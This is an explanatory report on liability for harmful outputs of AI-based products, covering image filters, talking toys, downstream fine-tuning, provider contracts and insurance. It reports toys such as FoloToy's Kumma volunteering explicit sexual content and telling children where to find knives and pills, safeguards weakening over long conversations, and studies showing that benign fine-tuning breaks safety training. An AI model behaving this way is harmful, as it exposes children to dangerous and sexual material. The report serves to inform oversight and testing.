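Some errors occur because the filter's rules don't suit the product. A medical website may need pictures of naked bodies that a family promotion must never show. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such differences, with 2,000 cases that pair 265 images with 28 content policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and family products. Almost every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others, so a filter could do well only by applying the policy given in each case.

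| Who or what judged the images | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Six specialised image filters | 47% to 53% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 67.8% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% |
| The researchers' own filter, larger version | 78.1% |
| People | 89.0% |

The specialised filters were close to useless on these cases, since random guessing would get half of them right. Song and colleagues deliberately chose borderline images, and the same filters would do much better on a mixture of landscapes and obvious pornography. But people on beaches wear little clothing, so a holiday promotion will produce many borderline images.

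The model provider can reduce its filter's errors, but it sets the filter for thousands of customers and cannot know that a lottery would object to an image of someone in a bikini. The app owner has to decide what output it will accept and tell the integrator, who can then add a second check that applies those rules.

### Chatbots and talking toys

A chatbot answer can be unsuitable even though the model provider would see nothing wrong with it. An adult who asks where people usually keep matches should get an answer, but a toy for five-year-olds should not give the same one. Most toy makers use general-purpose models, which were built mainly for adults.

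Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested three talking toys for its assessment *AI Toys*, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. All three had safeguards for sensitive subjects, but the testers judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. The testers raised sensitive subjects on purpose, so the share in ordinary play is probably lower. Common Sense Media attributes the problem to training the models on adult internet content and adding child-safety layers only afterwards. Children get past those layers unintentionally by asking things in unexpected ways.

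The toy maker could avoid much of this by choosing a model meant for children or by limiting the toy to prepared stories and games. A model provider could offer such a model or refuse to supply its models for toys aimed at young children.

Many app owners rely on the system prompt instead. It might tell the model to be a cheerful bear who talks to small children and avoids adult subjects. The model receives this as text, alongside the child's words. Training makes the model likely to follow such instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. Neumann and Singh classify system prompts as components that change how a model processes information, and safety filters as components that remove or suppress content. An instruction about tone is also easier to follow than a ban, because the model can apply it to every sentence, whereas a ban requires it to recognise each forbidden subject in whatever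 form it comes up. The model may therefore keep the cheerful tone while explaining something dangerous.

The integrator can back up the system prompt with a filter on the model's answers. If it doesn't, neither the provider nor the app owner is likely to notice that the filter is missing. Neumann and Singh add that the provider's rules, the developer's instructions and the user's settings can reinforce or contradict one another, which makes it hard to trace a bad answer to one of them.

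Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on, as PIRG found with the Kumma bear. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. One likely reason is that the model processes the conversation so far to produce each reply, and after an hour the system prompt is a small part of that text. Another is that earlier replies act as examples for the next one. If each answer goes slightly further than the one before, the model can end up saying something it would have refused to say at the start.

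Testers who start a new conversation after each question will miss failures that develop over a long one. The provider can train its models on longer conversations, and the integrator can end a session after a set time or use a filter that checks each answer on its own. Toy makers have a reason not to limit sessions, because a toy whose conversation resets every ten minutes is less fun.

Speech recognition errors are an additional risk in voice products. A toy converts the child's speech to text and sends the text to the model. If the conversion is wrong, the model answers a question the child never asked, and a filter that reads the transcript checks the wrong question too. Common Sense Media found that the toys struggled with background noise and sometimes responded to sounds that were not speech. It also warned that speech recognition performs differently with accents and with children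 who are still learning to pronounce words. It did not trace any particular harmful answer to a speech recognition error.

The integrator or its speech supplier could prevent some of these errors by having the toy ask the child to repeat the request when the software is unsure. Finding out afterwards whether a mishearing was to blame requires comparing the recording with the transcript, which a company can't do if it has already deleted the recording to protect the child's privacy.

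### Changes made downstream

A model can also become less safe after its provider has tested it. Firms use fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller set of examples, to teach a model a brand's style or a specialised task. This can weaken the model's safety training even when all the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the main explanations. Safety training seems to affect mostly the first words of a reply and a small part of the model's internal settings, so further training can easily disturb it and pull the model back towards what it learned from its much larger original data.

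*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on school mathematics problems, sentences labelled as positive or negative, and computer code. The models then complied with more harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) studied the same effect in three models that take speech as input, which makes it relevant to toys. It used four harmless datasets and two standard safety tests. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

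That figure is the worst case, and it came from harmless recordings that the researchers had selected with a filter. A firm's own data might do far less damage. Both experiments also measured how models respond to harmful requests, which most users never make. The results apply to innocent users only indirectly, because a fine-tuned model is less likely to refuse when a child's conversation drifts toward a dangerous subject. A firm that fine-tunes a model can keep the damage small by repeating the safety tests afterwards, but it may not think to do so, since it added nothing objectionable.

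Integrators can also start from an open-weight model that someone else has already modified. Giakoumoglou and colleagues cite research showing that many of the image models on CivitAI, a popular site for sharing them, exist to produce sexual or abusive pictures.

Loosening a filter takes much less work than fine-tuning, and integrators have a commercial reason to do it. Hao and colleagues note that users get frustrated when a filter blocks a harmless request without explanation. An agency whose client complains about blocked holiday pictures may choose OpenAI's "low" setting, or leave out the filter if it runs an open-weight model. A provider can see which setting a customer has chosen when the model runs on the provider's own service.

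Cost also pushes integrators toward less accurate models. In the test by Song and colleagues, one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models judged 60.2% of the cases correctly and took about a tenth of a second per image. Letting it reason at length raised its accuracy to 67.2% but increased the time to 13 seconds, which is a long wait for a visitor and expensive for the agency. A cheaper or older model is not always riskier, since the newer Stable Diffusion still tended to expose women's skin, as its predecessor did. The integrator has to test the model it intends to use rather than assume that a higher price or version number has solved the problem.

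Finally, the provider may replace the model after the app has passed its tests. Providers often sell a model under a dated name, which refers to the same version until they retire it, and under a general name, which they can switch to a newer version. An app that uses the general name can start behaving differently overnight, even if the agency has changed nothing. The new version may well be safer on average but worse for a particular app, because the agency adjusted that app's system prompt and filters to the old version.

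*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gives an idea of how much output can change with the model. It compared 3,200 pictures that Google's and OpenAI's image models produced from four neutral prompts, such as "a person" and "someone". Google's model produced men less than 15% of the time for every prompt. OpenAI's produced mostly men for three of the prompts and mostly women for "someone". The study did not measure sexual content, and two companies' models probably differ more than two versions of the same model. But an agency that tested its promotion on one of these models would have learned little about how the other portrays people.

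The provider can prevent surprises by announcing changes and keeping old versions available longer. The integrator can use the dated name and repeat its tests before moving to a new version. The app owner can't technically do either, but it can save a set of test requests and run them through its own app every week.

| Cause | Who could prevent it | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual material in training data | Model provider; integrator, by choosing another model | Anyone who generates and reviews many pictures |
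| Body or clothing invented around a cropped photo | Integrator, through the app's design; staff who edit photos | Integrator; person in the picture |
| Filter misses a borderline picture | Model provider; integrator, with a check based on the app owner's rules | Integrator, by reviewing pictures the filter passed; users |
| Model for adults answers a child | App owner and integrator, through choice of model; model provider | App owner, in testing; parents |
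| Model does not follow the system prompt | Integrator, by adding a filter | Integrator |
| Safeguards weaken in a long conversation | Model provider; integrator, by limiting sessions | Integrator, from full transcripts; model provider, if it keeps logs |
| Misheard speech | Integrator or speech supplier | Whoever holds both recording and transcript |
| Fine-tuning weakens safety training | Firm that does the fine-tuning | The same firm, by repeating safety tests |
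| Filter loosened or left out | Integrator; app owner, by forbidding it | Integrator; model provider, for its own filter |
| Cheaper or older model with weaker safeguards | Integrator; app owner, by paying for a better one | Integrator, by comparing models |
| Model replaced after testing | Model provider, with notice and fixed versions; integrator, by using a dated version | Model provider; integrator or app owner, by repeating tests |

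## What do model contracts make the app owner promise, and who pays when it goes wrong?

An app owner may have agreed to pay for a harmful output that the model provider could have prevented. Model providers' standard contracts make the app owner responsible for checking the output and deciding whether to show it to anyone. Providers promise to cover some copyright claims, but not claims over sexual or dangerous output. If someone sues the provider over that kind of output, the app owner will often have to pay the provider's costs.

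The customer in these contracts is whoever opened the account. When an advertising agency builds a promotion for a lottery, the customer is usually the agency, and the lottery may have no contract with the model provider. In that case, the lottery depends on whatever the agency has promised it.

### The customer answers for the output

xAI's business terms now come from SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, which sells access to Grok. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, are the bluntest of the three sets compared here. SpaceXSI accepts no liability for losses arising from an output, except where the agreement expressly provides otherwise. It warns that outputs may be "objectionable, inappropriate, offensive" and makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating them before relying on them or distributing them. The customer also answers for everything its own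 users do.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state the same duty in milder terms. The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first, and must warn users to check factual statements. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the version it captured to 17 June 2025.

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy and appropriateness. OpenAI replaced it with a version dated 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas reports still caps a customer's recovery at twelve months of fees and covers intellectual property claims. The sentence making the customer responsible for outputs also appears in the terms that the US government approved for federal buyers in April 2026.

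For an instant picture promotion, the agency has to rely on testing and filters to meet this duty, and it is still responsible for any picture they miss.

The providers promise little about quality in return. OpenAI warrants that its service will match its documentation and otherwise supplies it "as is". OpenAI does not promise in its image guide that the default filter will catch everything, so missing one picture probably does not breach that warranty. SpaceXSI gives a similar warranty but excludes problems caused by outputs or by the customer's own app. Even when the warranty applies, the customer's only remedy is a repair or workaround, or a refund of unused fees. Anthropic does not promise any level of performance.

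An integrator that runs an open-weight model gets even less protection. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004. Users take the model "as is" and bear the risks of using it. The developer accepts no liability unless the law requires it or the developer has agreed to it in writing. Because the licence is free, the integrator also has no fees to claim back.

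### Forbidden content and products for children

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, both forbid non-consensual intimate images and the sexualisation of children. Anthropic also forbids sexually explicit content in general, including erotic chats between adults and a chatbot, but OpenAI has no such general ban. An app for adults could therefore comply with OpenAI's policy and break Anthropic's, so an integrator that switches models has to check the new provider's rules.

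App owners may not expect some of the rules. OpenAI forbids the use of its services for real-money gambling. A lottery's free holiday picture probably doesn't count as gambling, but a chatbot that helped visitors buy tickets might. New York's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners what the law allowed, would face obstacles under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice that needs a licence. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice on a user's legal rights before the user receives it.

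The rules are less clear about accidents. Both companies forbid using their services "for" or "to create" certain things, which suggests that the rules cover intended uses. Nobody built the Washington's Lottery site to make intimate pictures of visitors, so a customer in that position could argue that it broke no rule. The provider could answer that the site still made an intimate picture of a woman who had not agreed to one. OpenAI's ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate content applies more clearly to accidents, because a talking toy can do that without anyone intending it. This affects who pays, because customers promise to cover the provider's losses from forbidden uses.

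The policies also restrict testing. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and trying to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic forbids deliberately trying to make its models produce harmful output without its authorisation. OpenAI doesn't explain in its policy whether a customer's tests of its own app count as unsolicited. A toy maker that wants to try to provoke harmful output from its own product before launch would be wise to ask the model provider for permission.

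For products that children use, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required the customer to admit minors only if a parent or guardian had consented. In March 2026 the company released sample safety rules that developers can add to apps for teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented them as a starting point, not a guarantee.

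Anthropic publishes separate guidelines for organisations whose products let minors interact directly with its models. These organisations should add safeguards suited to their product, such as age checks, content filters, monitoring and guidance for young users. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI system and state publicly that they comply with child safety and privacy law. Anthropic may supply a system prompt for child safety, but it warns that such measures are "not infallible". It says it will audit these organisations periodically. The technical safeguards are recommendations at first. If Anthropic finds many violations, it may ask an organisation to add them as a condition of keeping its account, but children may already have seen harmful output by then.

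In the table, the OpenAI column combines the May 2025 agreement with the company's policies and service terms of November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer | User of the model |
| Forbidden sexual content | Non-consensual intimate content; sexualising minors or exposing them to sexual content | Non-consensual intimate images; sexualising minors; all sexually explicit content | Set out in a separate policy | No rule |
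| Products for minors | Parental consent | Age checks, filters and monitoring recommended; AI disclosure required | No specific safeguards in the main agreement | No rule |
| Other safeguards | Professional involvement in licensed advice | Qualified review of high-risk advice | Enforceable terms with end users | None |
| Warranty | Service matches documentation | None on performance | Service matches documentation, with exceptions for outputs and customers' apps | None |
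| Provider covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, except those arising from customers' apps | Nothing |
| Customer covers | Claims about its app, its content or a breach | Claims about inputs or forbidden uses | Claims about its app, forbidden uses and several other matters | Claims caused by extra promises it makes to others |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities and the customer's breaches of the usage policy | No liability unless the law requires it or the developer has agreed to it |

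### Who covers whose losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI each promise to defend a customer who is sued for infringing intellectual property by using the service, and to pay the resulting costs. IBM, Google and other companies already offered such protection when Anthropic introduced its version, according to a law article on Mondaq. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI make no similar promise for claims about a humiliating picture or a toy's dangerous advice.

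Providers can reasonably argue for treating copyright claims differently from claims over harmful outputs. Copyright disputes often concern the training data, which customers did not choose and cannot inspect. Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on the app, including its users' ages, its system prompt and any extra filters. But training data also helps to explain why image models undress women, and customers don't control that data either. The argument therefore justifies only part of the difference. Customer demand probably explains some of the rest, since large companies were reluctant to buy AI tools that might expose them to copyright suits.

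The copyright promise also protects a wrapper app less than it appears to. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude outputs that the customer changed or combined with another company's products or services. An agency that adds a lottery's logo to a picture and shows it on its own website may have done both. The promise also does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. OpenAI might argue that choosing the "low" filter setting counts, although it offers that setting itself. OpenAI excludes beta services from all its indemnities, so an agency that builds on a preview model has no cover.

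Anthropic similarly excludes claims to the extent they arise from combining its service with other technology. SpaceXSI goes further and excludes claims that arise from "Bundled Services", its term for products customers build on its API. An app owner therefore has very little protection, though a company whose employees use Grok in the office may be well protected.

The customer also promises to cover the provider, and the scope of that promise varies. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, it applied to any outside claim related to the customer's app or content, even if the customer had done nothing wrong. If a visitor sued OpenAI over a picture from the holiday promotion, the agency would have had to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages.

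SpaceXSI's clause is about as broad and expressly includes claims by the app's users. But Texas law governs the agreement, and the Texas Supreme Court held in *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987) that an indemnity covers the indemnified party's own negligence only if the contract expressly provides for it. The clause does not mention SpaceXSI's negligence, so a customer could refuse to pay if a court found the company negligent.

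Anthropic requires a narrower promise from customers. Of the three providers, it leaves the app owner with the best arguments for refusing to pay. The promise covers claims related to inputs, other data the customer provides, and uses that break certain rules. Read broadly, the part about inputs still covers almost everything, because every answer from a talking toy follows something a child said, which is an input. A narrow reading would limit it to complaints about the input itself, such as a user uploading someone else's private photo. The customer also doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

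A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. All three contracts cap both sides' liability at twelve months of fees, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. This exception favors the provider, because the customer's largest likely debt to it is the indemnity for claims about the customer's app, which has no limit. No indemnity covers harmful outputs, the customer's largest likely claim against the provider, so the cap limits what the customer can recover for them. SpaceXSI also removes the cap when the customer breaches its usage policy.

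OpenAI and SpaceXSI also lift their caps for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, meaning extreme carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing. To get past the cap this way, a customer would have to prove something much worse than an ordinary filter error. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows.

Large buyers can get better terms. In the version for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI left out the customer's indemnity. The liability cap does not apply to death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI also gave up its general right to suspend a customer for breaking its policies, though it can still suspend the service in a security emergency or when the law requires it. Federal law restricts agencies from making open-ended promises to pay, so OpenAI probably had little choice about the indemnity. A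 small marketing agency building a promotion isn't covered by that law and would find it hard to negotiate the same changes.

These terms protect a federal agency only if it buys the service under them, and a plain link like the one on realfood.gov may not involve a purchase.

### How the promises travel down the chain

A customer who buys access to a model through another company is still bound by the model provider's rules. Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who buy through cloud companies or authorised resellers, as well as the people who use the finished product. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a page of AWS terms for that service, reproduces Anthropic's commercial terms, so an agency that uses Claude through Amazon still makes promises to Anthropic.

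Software vendors can pass the same terms to their customers with a single sentence. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows a clause, found in three software contracts, that binds the buyer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can change those terms on 30 days' notice, so the buyer has also agreed to future versions. The clause clearly gives the buyer the duties of an Anthropic customer, but it is much less clear whether the buyer also gets the copyright protection that Anthropic promises its customers.

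A contract can also fix which version of the terms applies. For sales through the government reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's service-specific terms are attached to the order as they stood on the order's start date, so the buyer can read everything it has agreed to.

SpaceXSI requires its customers to have enforceable terms with their users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own agreement does, but it lets customers choose the wording. The terms for a lottery's visitors may therefore include a clause, written by the agency, that protects a model company they have never heard of.

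Since 20 November 2026, companies whose services let others use OpenAI's models directly, such as gateways and resellers, have needed OpenAI's approval. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its features, so the rule does not affect an ordinary advertising agency. But OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers to transfer API keys, the codes that identify an account. If the agency hands a finished promotion to the lottery, the lottery therefore needs its own account. It then becomes the customer and makes all the promises.

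Much depends on the contract between the agency and the app owner, and such contracts rarely become public. Washington's Lottery did not disclose whether its rule about clothing was in a contract, or what its developers owed it if a picture broke that rule. Without a specific clause, a lottery would have to argue that a site that generates pictures of its visitors undressed is not the site it ordered. The agency could reply that it had installed the agreed settings and that no image model is perfect. A clause making the agency liable for any picture that breaks the rules, whatever the cause, would avoid that argument, but the agency might charge more for it or refuse to accept it.

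The provider's contract may also limit what its customers tell the public. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. An agency bound by that clause could not freely tell a reporter which model had produced a picture. Its client, such as Washington's Lottery, could answer unless the agency had passed on the restriction. It is not known whether the lottery or its developers were under such a clause when the spokesperson declined to name the model. SpaceXSI forbids the use of its name without approval and treats the contract's terms as confidential. Anthropic's publicity clause doesn't restrict the customer in this way, and Anthropic may name the customer unless the customer opts out.

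SpaceXSI requires customers to send personal data only through a version of its API that keeps no copies. A selfie is personal data, so a holiday promotion built on Grok would have to use that version. SpaceXSI would delete each selfie and generated picture within an hour and could not produce them later, even for a court. The customer has to keep its own copies if it wants evidence, and it must cover SpaceXSI against claims arising from the deletion.

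### Why these contracts do not bind the injured person

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so a woman who gets a topless picture from a lottery's website is not bound by the agency's liability cap with the model provider. She can sue the lottery, the agency, the provider or all three if the law gives her a claim. The contracts only affect how those companies divide the cost afterwards. Providers ask customers to indemnify them against outside claims because the contracts cannot prevent those claims.

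SpaceXSI states that it has no direct contract with its customers' users. This helps it defend against a user's claim that it broke a promise, but does not rule out a claim that it was careless or supplied a defective product. Whether such a claim would succeed depends on the law, not on SpaceXSI's terms.

The visitor may have accepted other terms by ticking a box on the lottery's site. Those terms may limit what she can recover or require private arbitration, to the extent that a court finds them valid. They are weaker against children, who can usually cancel their contracts, and weaker still for a toy that talks to whoever is in the room, because a visiting friend of the child has not accepted any terms.

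A toy maker could also face a claim over an injured child long after it had lost the right to recover any of the money from SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's customers have two years and one day to bring a claim against it, while many American states delay the deadline for an injured child's claim until the child grows up.

### A worked example

*This example and its figures are hypothetical.* An agency builds a holiday-picture promotion for a lottery. Visitors make 40,000 pictures, and the agency pays the model provider 5 cents for each, or $2,000 in total. This is its only purchase from the provider in the past year. The provider's terms match OpenAI's of May 2025. The agency charges the lottery $80,000 and promises to cover up to that amount in losses from unsuitable pictures.

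One visitor gets a sexual picture of herself, which spreads online. A court awards her $250,000.

Suppose first that she sues only the lottery, whose name is on the site. The lottery spends $40,000 on lawyers, bringing its total loss to $290,000. It recovers $80,000 from the agency, which reduces its loss to $210,000. The agency can try to recover its $80,000 from the provider, but the cap limits it to $2,000. Even to get that, the agency must show that the provider broke a promise, and the provider made few. The provider could also argue that the loss was indirect and therefore excluded altogether. At best, the agency loses $78,000.

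Now suppose she sues the provider instead and wins the same amount, and the provider spends $60,000 on its defence. The provider loses $310,000. The agency promised to cover claims related to its app, and the cap does not apply to that promise, so the agency owes the provider the full amount, which is 155 times what it paid for the pictures. The lottery pays nothing because it made no promise to cover the agency.

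The agency may not have the money. If it can raise only $100,000 before it fails, the provider has to bear the remaining $210,000.

| Who bears the loss | Lottery sued; agency recovers the most it can | Provider sued; agency can pay | Provider sued; agency has only $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $210,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Agency | $78,000 | $310,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider | $2,000 | $0 | $210,000 |
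| Total | $290,000 | $310,000 | $310,000 |

The agency's loss changes by more than $200,000 depending on whom the visitor sues, even though the picture and the injury are the same. A provider that sells to thousands of small firms also has limited protection, because many of those firms could not keep their promises after a serious injury.

Timing also matters, because OpenAI's cap was based on what the customer had paid in the twelve months before the event. If the picture had appeared on the promotion's third day, the agency might have paid $100 or nothing by then, and the cap would have been the same amount.

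If a photographer had instead sued the agency for copyright infringement, the provider would have owed the agency the full damages and legal costs, without a cap, unless one of the exceptions applied. The logo in the corner of the picture alone might have triggered one.

### What insurance pays for

The lottery and the agency may hope that an insurer will pay their share. Many American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which usually has one part for bodily injury and property damage and another for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some invasions of privacy. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for claims arising from generative AI under both parts. Form CG 40 48 removes it only under the personal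 and advertising injury part. Form CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies.

For a lottery, the narrow exclusion may be almost as bad as the broad one. A humiliating picture is more like an invasion of privacy than a bodily injury, so the claim would probably fall under the part of the policy that both exclusions affect. The difference matters more to a toy maker. If a child is burned after following a toy's advice, the bodily injury cover remains in place under the narrow exclusion but not under the broad one. Insurers decide whether to add these forms, so two agencies doing the same work can have different cover.

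Specialist policies fill some of the gap. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The German insurer Munich Re sells aiSure, which also pays out when a model falls short of an agreed level of performance. This kind of cover suits a chatbot whose error rate jumps from 5% to 15% better than it suits the holiday promotion, because the model may have produced sexual pictures at the same rate in testing, one in several thousand.

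An agency also needs to check whether its insurance covers the promises in its contracts, because liability policies often exclude or restrict losses that a business has agreed to take on. The agency in the example could be covered for a visitor's claim against it but not for the $310,000 it owes the provider.

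## Do model providers check what is built on their models?

Model providers can cut off customers who break their rules, but most of the big ones let a customer start building without asking what it plans to sell. After that, they rely on automated monitoring and complaints from outsiders. AI toys offer the best evidence of how well this works, because outsiders have tested the toys and have also tried signing up with providers as toy makers. In the best-known cases, outsiders found the fault after the toy had gone on sale, and the provider either acted on the findings or could not confirm that the toy used its model.

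### Tests of talking toys in 2025

PIRG has published a yearly report on dangerous toys for four decades, mostly about hazards such as lead and choking. Its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) added toys that run on AI chatbots. PIRG bought four: FoloToy's Kumma bear, two small robots called Miko 3 and Robot MINI, and a stuffed rocket called Grok, which is made by the American firm Curio and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to test. Curio marketed its rocket for ages 3 to 12 and Miko marketed the Miko 3 for ages 5 to 10, while FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

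The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the age to 5 on the two toys that had an age setting. The toys could answer the same question differently on another try, so Murray and colleagues call their results a sample. The tests show what the toys could produce, but not how often a child would hear it.

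In short exchanges, all three toys usually dodged questions about sex and drugs or sent the user to an adult, though Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma also said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags are usually kept. In longer conversations, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that nobody had mentioned. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the questions they asked. That is only partly reassuring, because once sex had come up, Kumma kept adding explicit material without being asked.

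Curio's rocket kept to its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so it hardly had long conversations. This probably made it a duller companion, but it also left fewer ways for a conversation to drift. Miko 3 still said where to find matches, and a New York Times reporter's friend got another Curio toy to say where to find several dangerous objects after pressing it harder.

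PIRG's next round of tests, in December 2025, added a talking bunny from the company Alilo. Landymore reported in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that Alilo sold it on Amazon for $84.99 for children aged three and up and advertised it as running on a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bunny also described sexual practices and brought some up unprompted. Conversations took about twenty minutes to reach such subjects, compared with ten for Kumma.

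| Toy | Model supplier, as far as outsiders could tell | Questions about dangerous objects | Adult subjects in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's Kumma | OpenAI by default, with Mistral as an option | Gave several locations; explained how to light a match | Explicit |
| Curio's Grok | OpenAI and Perplexity appear in the privacy small print | Refused most | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Not disclosed | Refused most; located matches and plastic bags | Could not hold a long conversation |
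| Alilo's bunny | OpenAI, according to Alilo's advertising | Gave locations when PIRG tested it again in 2026 | Explicit |

Curio's small print suggests that its rocket ran on an OpenAI model, as FoloToy's bear did. If so, the toy makers' own safeguards would explain much of why the rocket mostly refused and the bear did not. That would support OpenAI's position that the companies building on its models must keep children safe. It would also suggest that OpenAI could reasonably have asked FoloToy to show safeguards as good as Curio's before the bear went on sale.

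### How often toys give unsuitable answers

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers judged 27% of outputs inappropriate for children. They tested three toys: Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's plush toy Grem. They asked the toys set questions and also played with them freely, then judged the answers against the organisation's own standards for each age. The inappropriate answers included risky advice and poor personal boundaries, so the figure covers far more than the explicit material PIRG found.

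In a poll Common Sense Media published with the assessment, only 4% of parents whose children used an AI toy reported that it had said something inappropriate, and another 33% were unsure. Common Sense Media concludes that the true rate is much higher than parents report. But the assessment's 27% is a share of answers, while the poll's 4% is a share of families. If 27% of answers in ordinary play were inappropriate, a family would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one in the first ten answers, and most parents would surely have noticed within a week. It seems more likely that the rate in ordinary play is well below 27% and that parents also miss many inappropriate answers, since many children play with these toys alone.

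In January 2026, Common Sense Media advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 and under. Its institute lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, though it says it keeps full editorial control. Any bias from that funding would presumably favour the AI companies, so the funding is no reason to think the toys did better than the assessment found.

### FoloToy's suspension and return

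PIRG published its findings on Kumma on 13 November 2025. By mid-November, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy had stopped selling all its toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. Later that month, FoloToy put the toys back on sale. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the audit consisted of what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety software.

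Kumma's owners choose its model on a FoloToy web page. When sales resumed, that page offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released the same month. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered a request to confirm this.

In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1. Both statements leave room for doubt, because a menu on FoloToy's website doesn't prove which model answers a child, and OpenAI can vouch only for the accounts it knows belong to FoloToy. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened a new account or bought access through a reseller. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy might instead have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The GPT-5.1 label would still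 have been false in that case, because OpenAI has not released that model's weights.

OpenAI could have narrowed this down fairly simply by buying a bear, speaking an unusual sentence to it and searching its own logs for the words. A match would have identified the account. The search would fail if the account belonged to a customer whose content OpenAI does not keep, or if a cloud company held the logs, but OpenAI would have learned something even from a failed search. Landymore complains that OpenAI refused to give any meaningful clarification.

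The episode did improve the bear. In December, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained sexual practices or how to light matches. FoloToy had changed the selection of models and says it also strengthened its moderation, so it is hard to tell which change helped. The effect of the suspension is also hard to separate from that of bad publicity just before Christmas.

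OpenAI's suspension could not have fixed everything that PIRG found. Kumma was running on a model from the French company Mistral when it gave Murray and colleagues the instructions for lighting a match. FoloToy could have lost its OpenAI account and still sold a bear that gave those instructions. (Landymore attributes the answers about knives and pills to the Mistral model as well, but PIRG attributes them to GPT-4o.) Each provider polices its own model, and no provider was responsible for checking the whole bear.

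Alilo's bunny exposed a different weakness in provider checks. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and saw no traffic from its domain, which left open whether the bunny reached OpenAI's models through another company's account. The bunny was still on sale a year after Kumma's suspension. When PIRG retested it for a November 2026 report, it again gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

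### Signing up to build a toy

In early 2026, PIRG researchers tested the providers by applying for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. All except Anthropic asked "no substantive vetting questions", in PIRG's words, and requested only basic details such as an email address and a card number. Anthropic asked how the applicant intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

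The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. So Anthropic's questions did not keep a simulated toy off its platform, at least not at that stage. They may still have been useful, since a provider can compare a written answer with what the account later does. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children.

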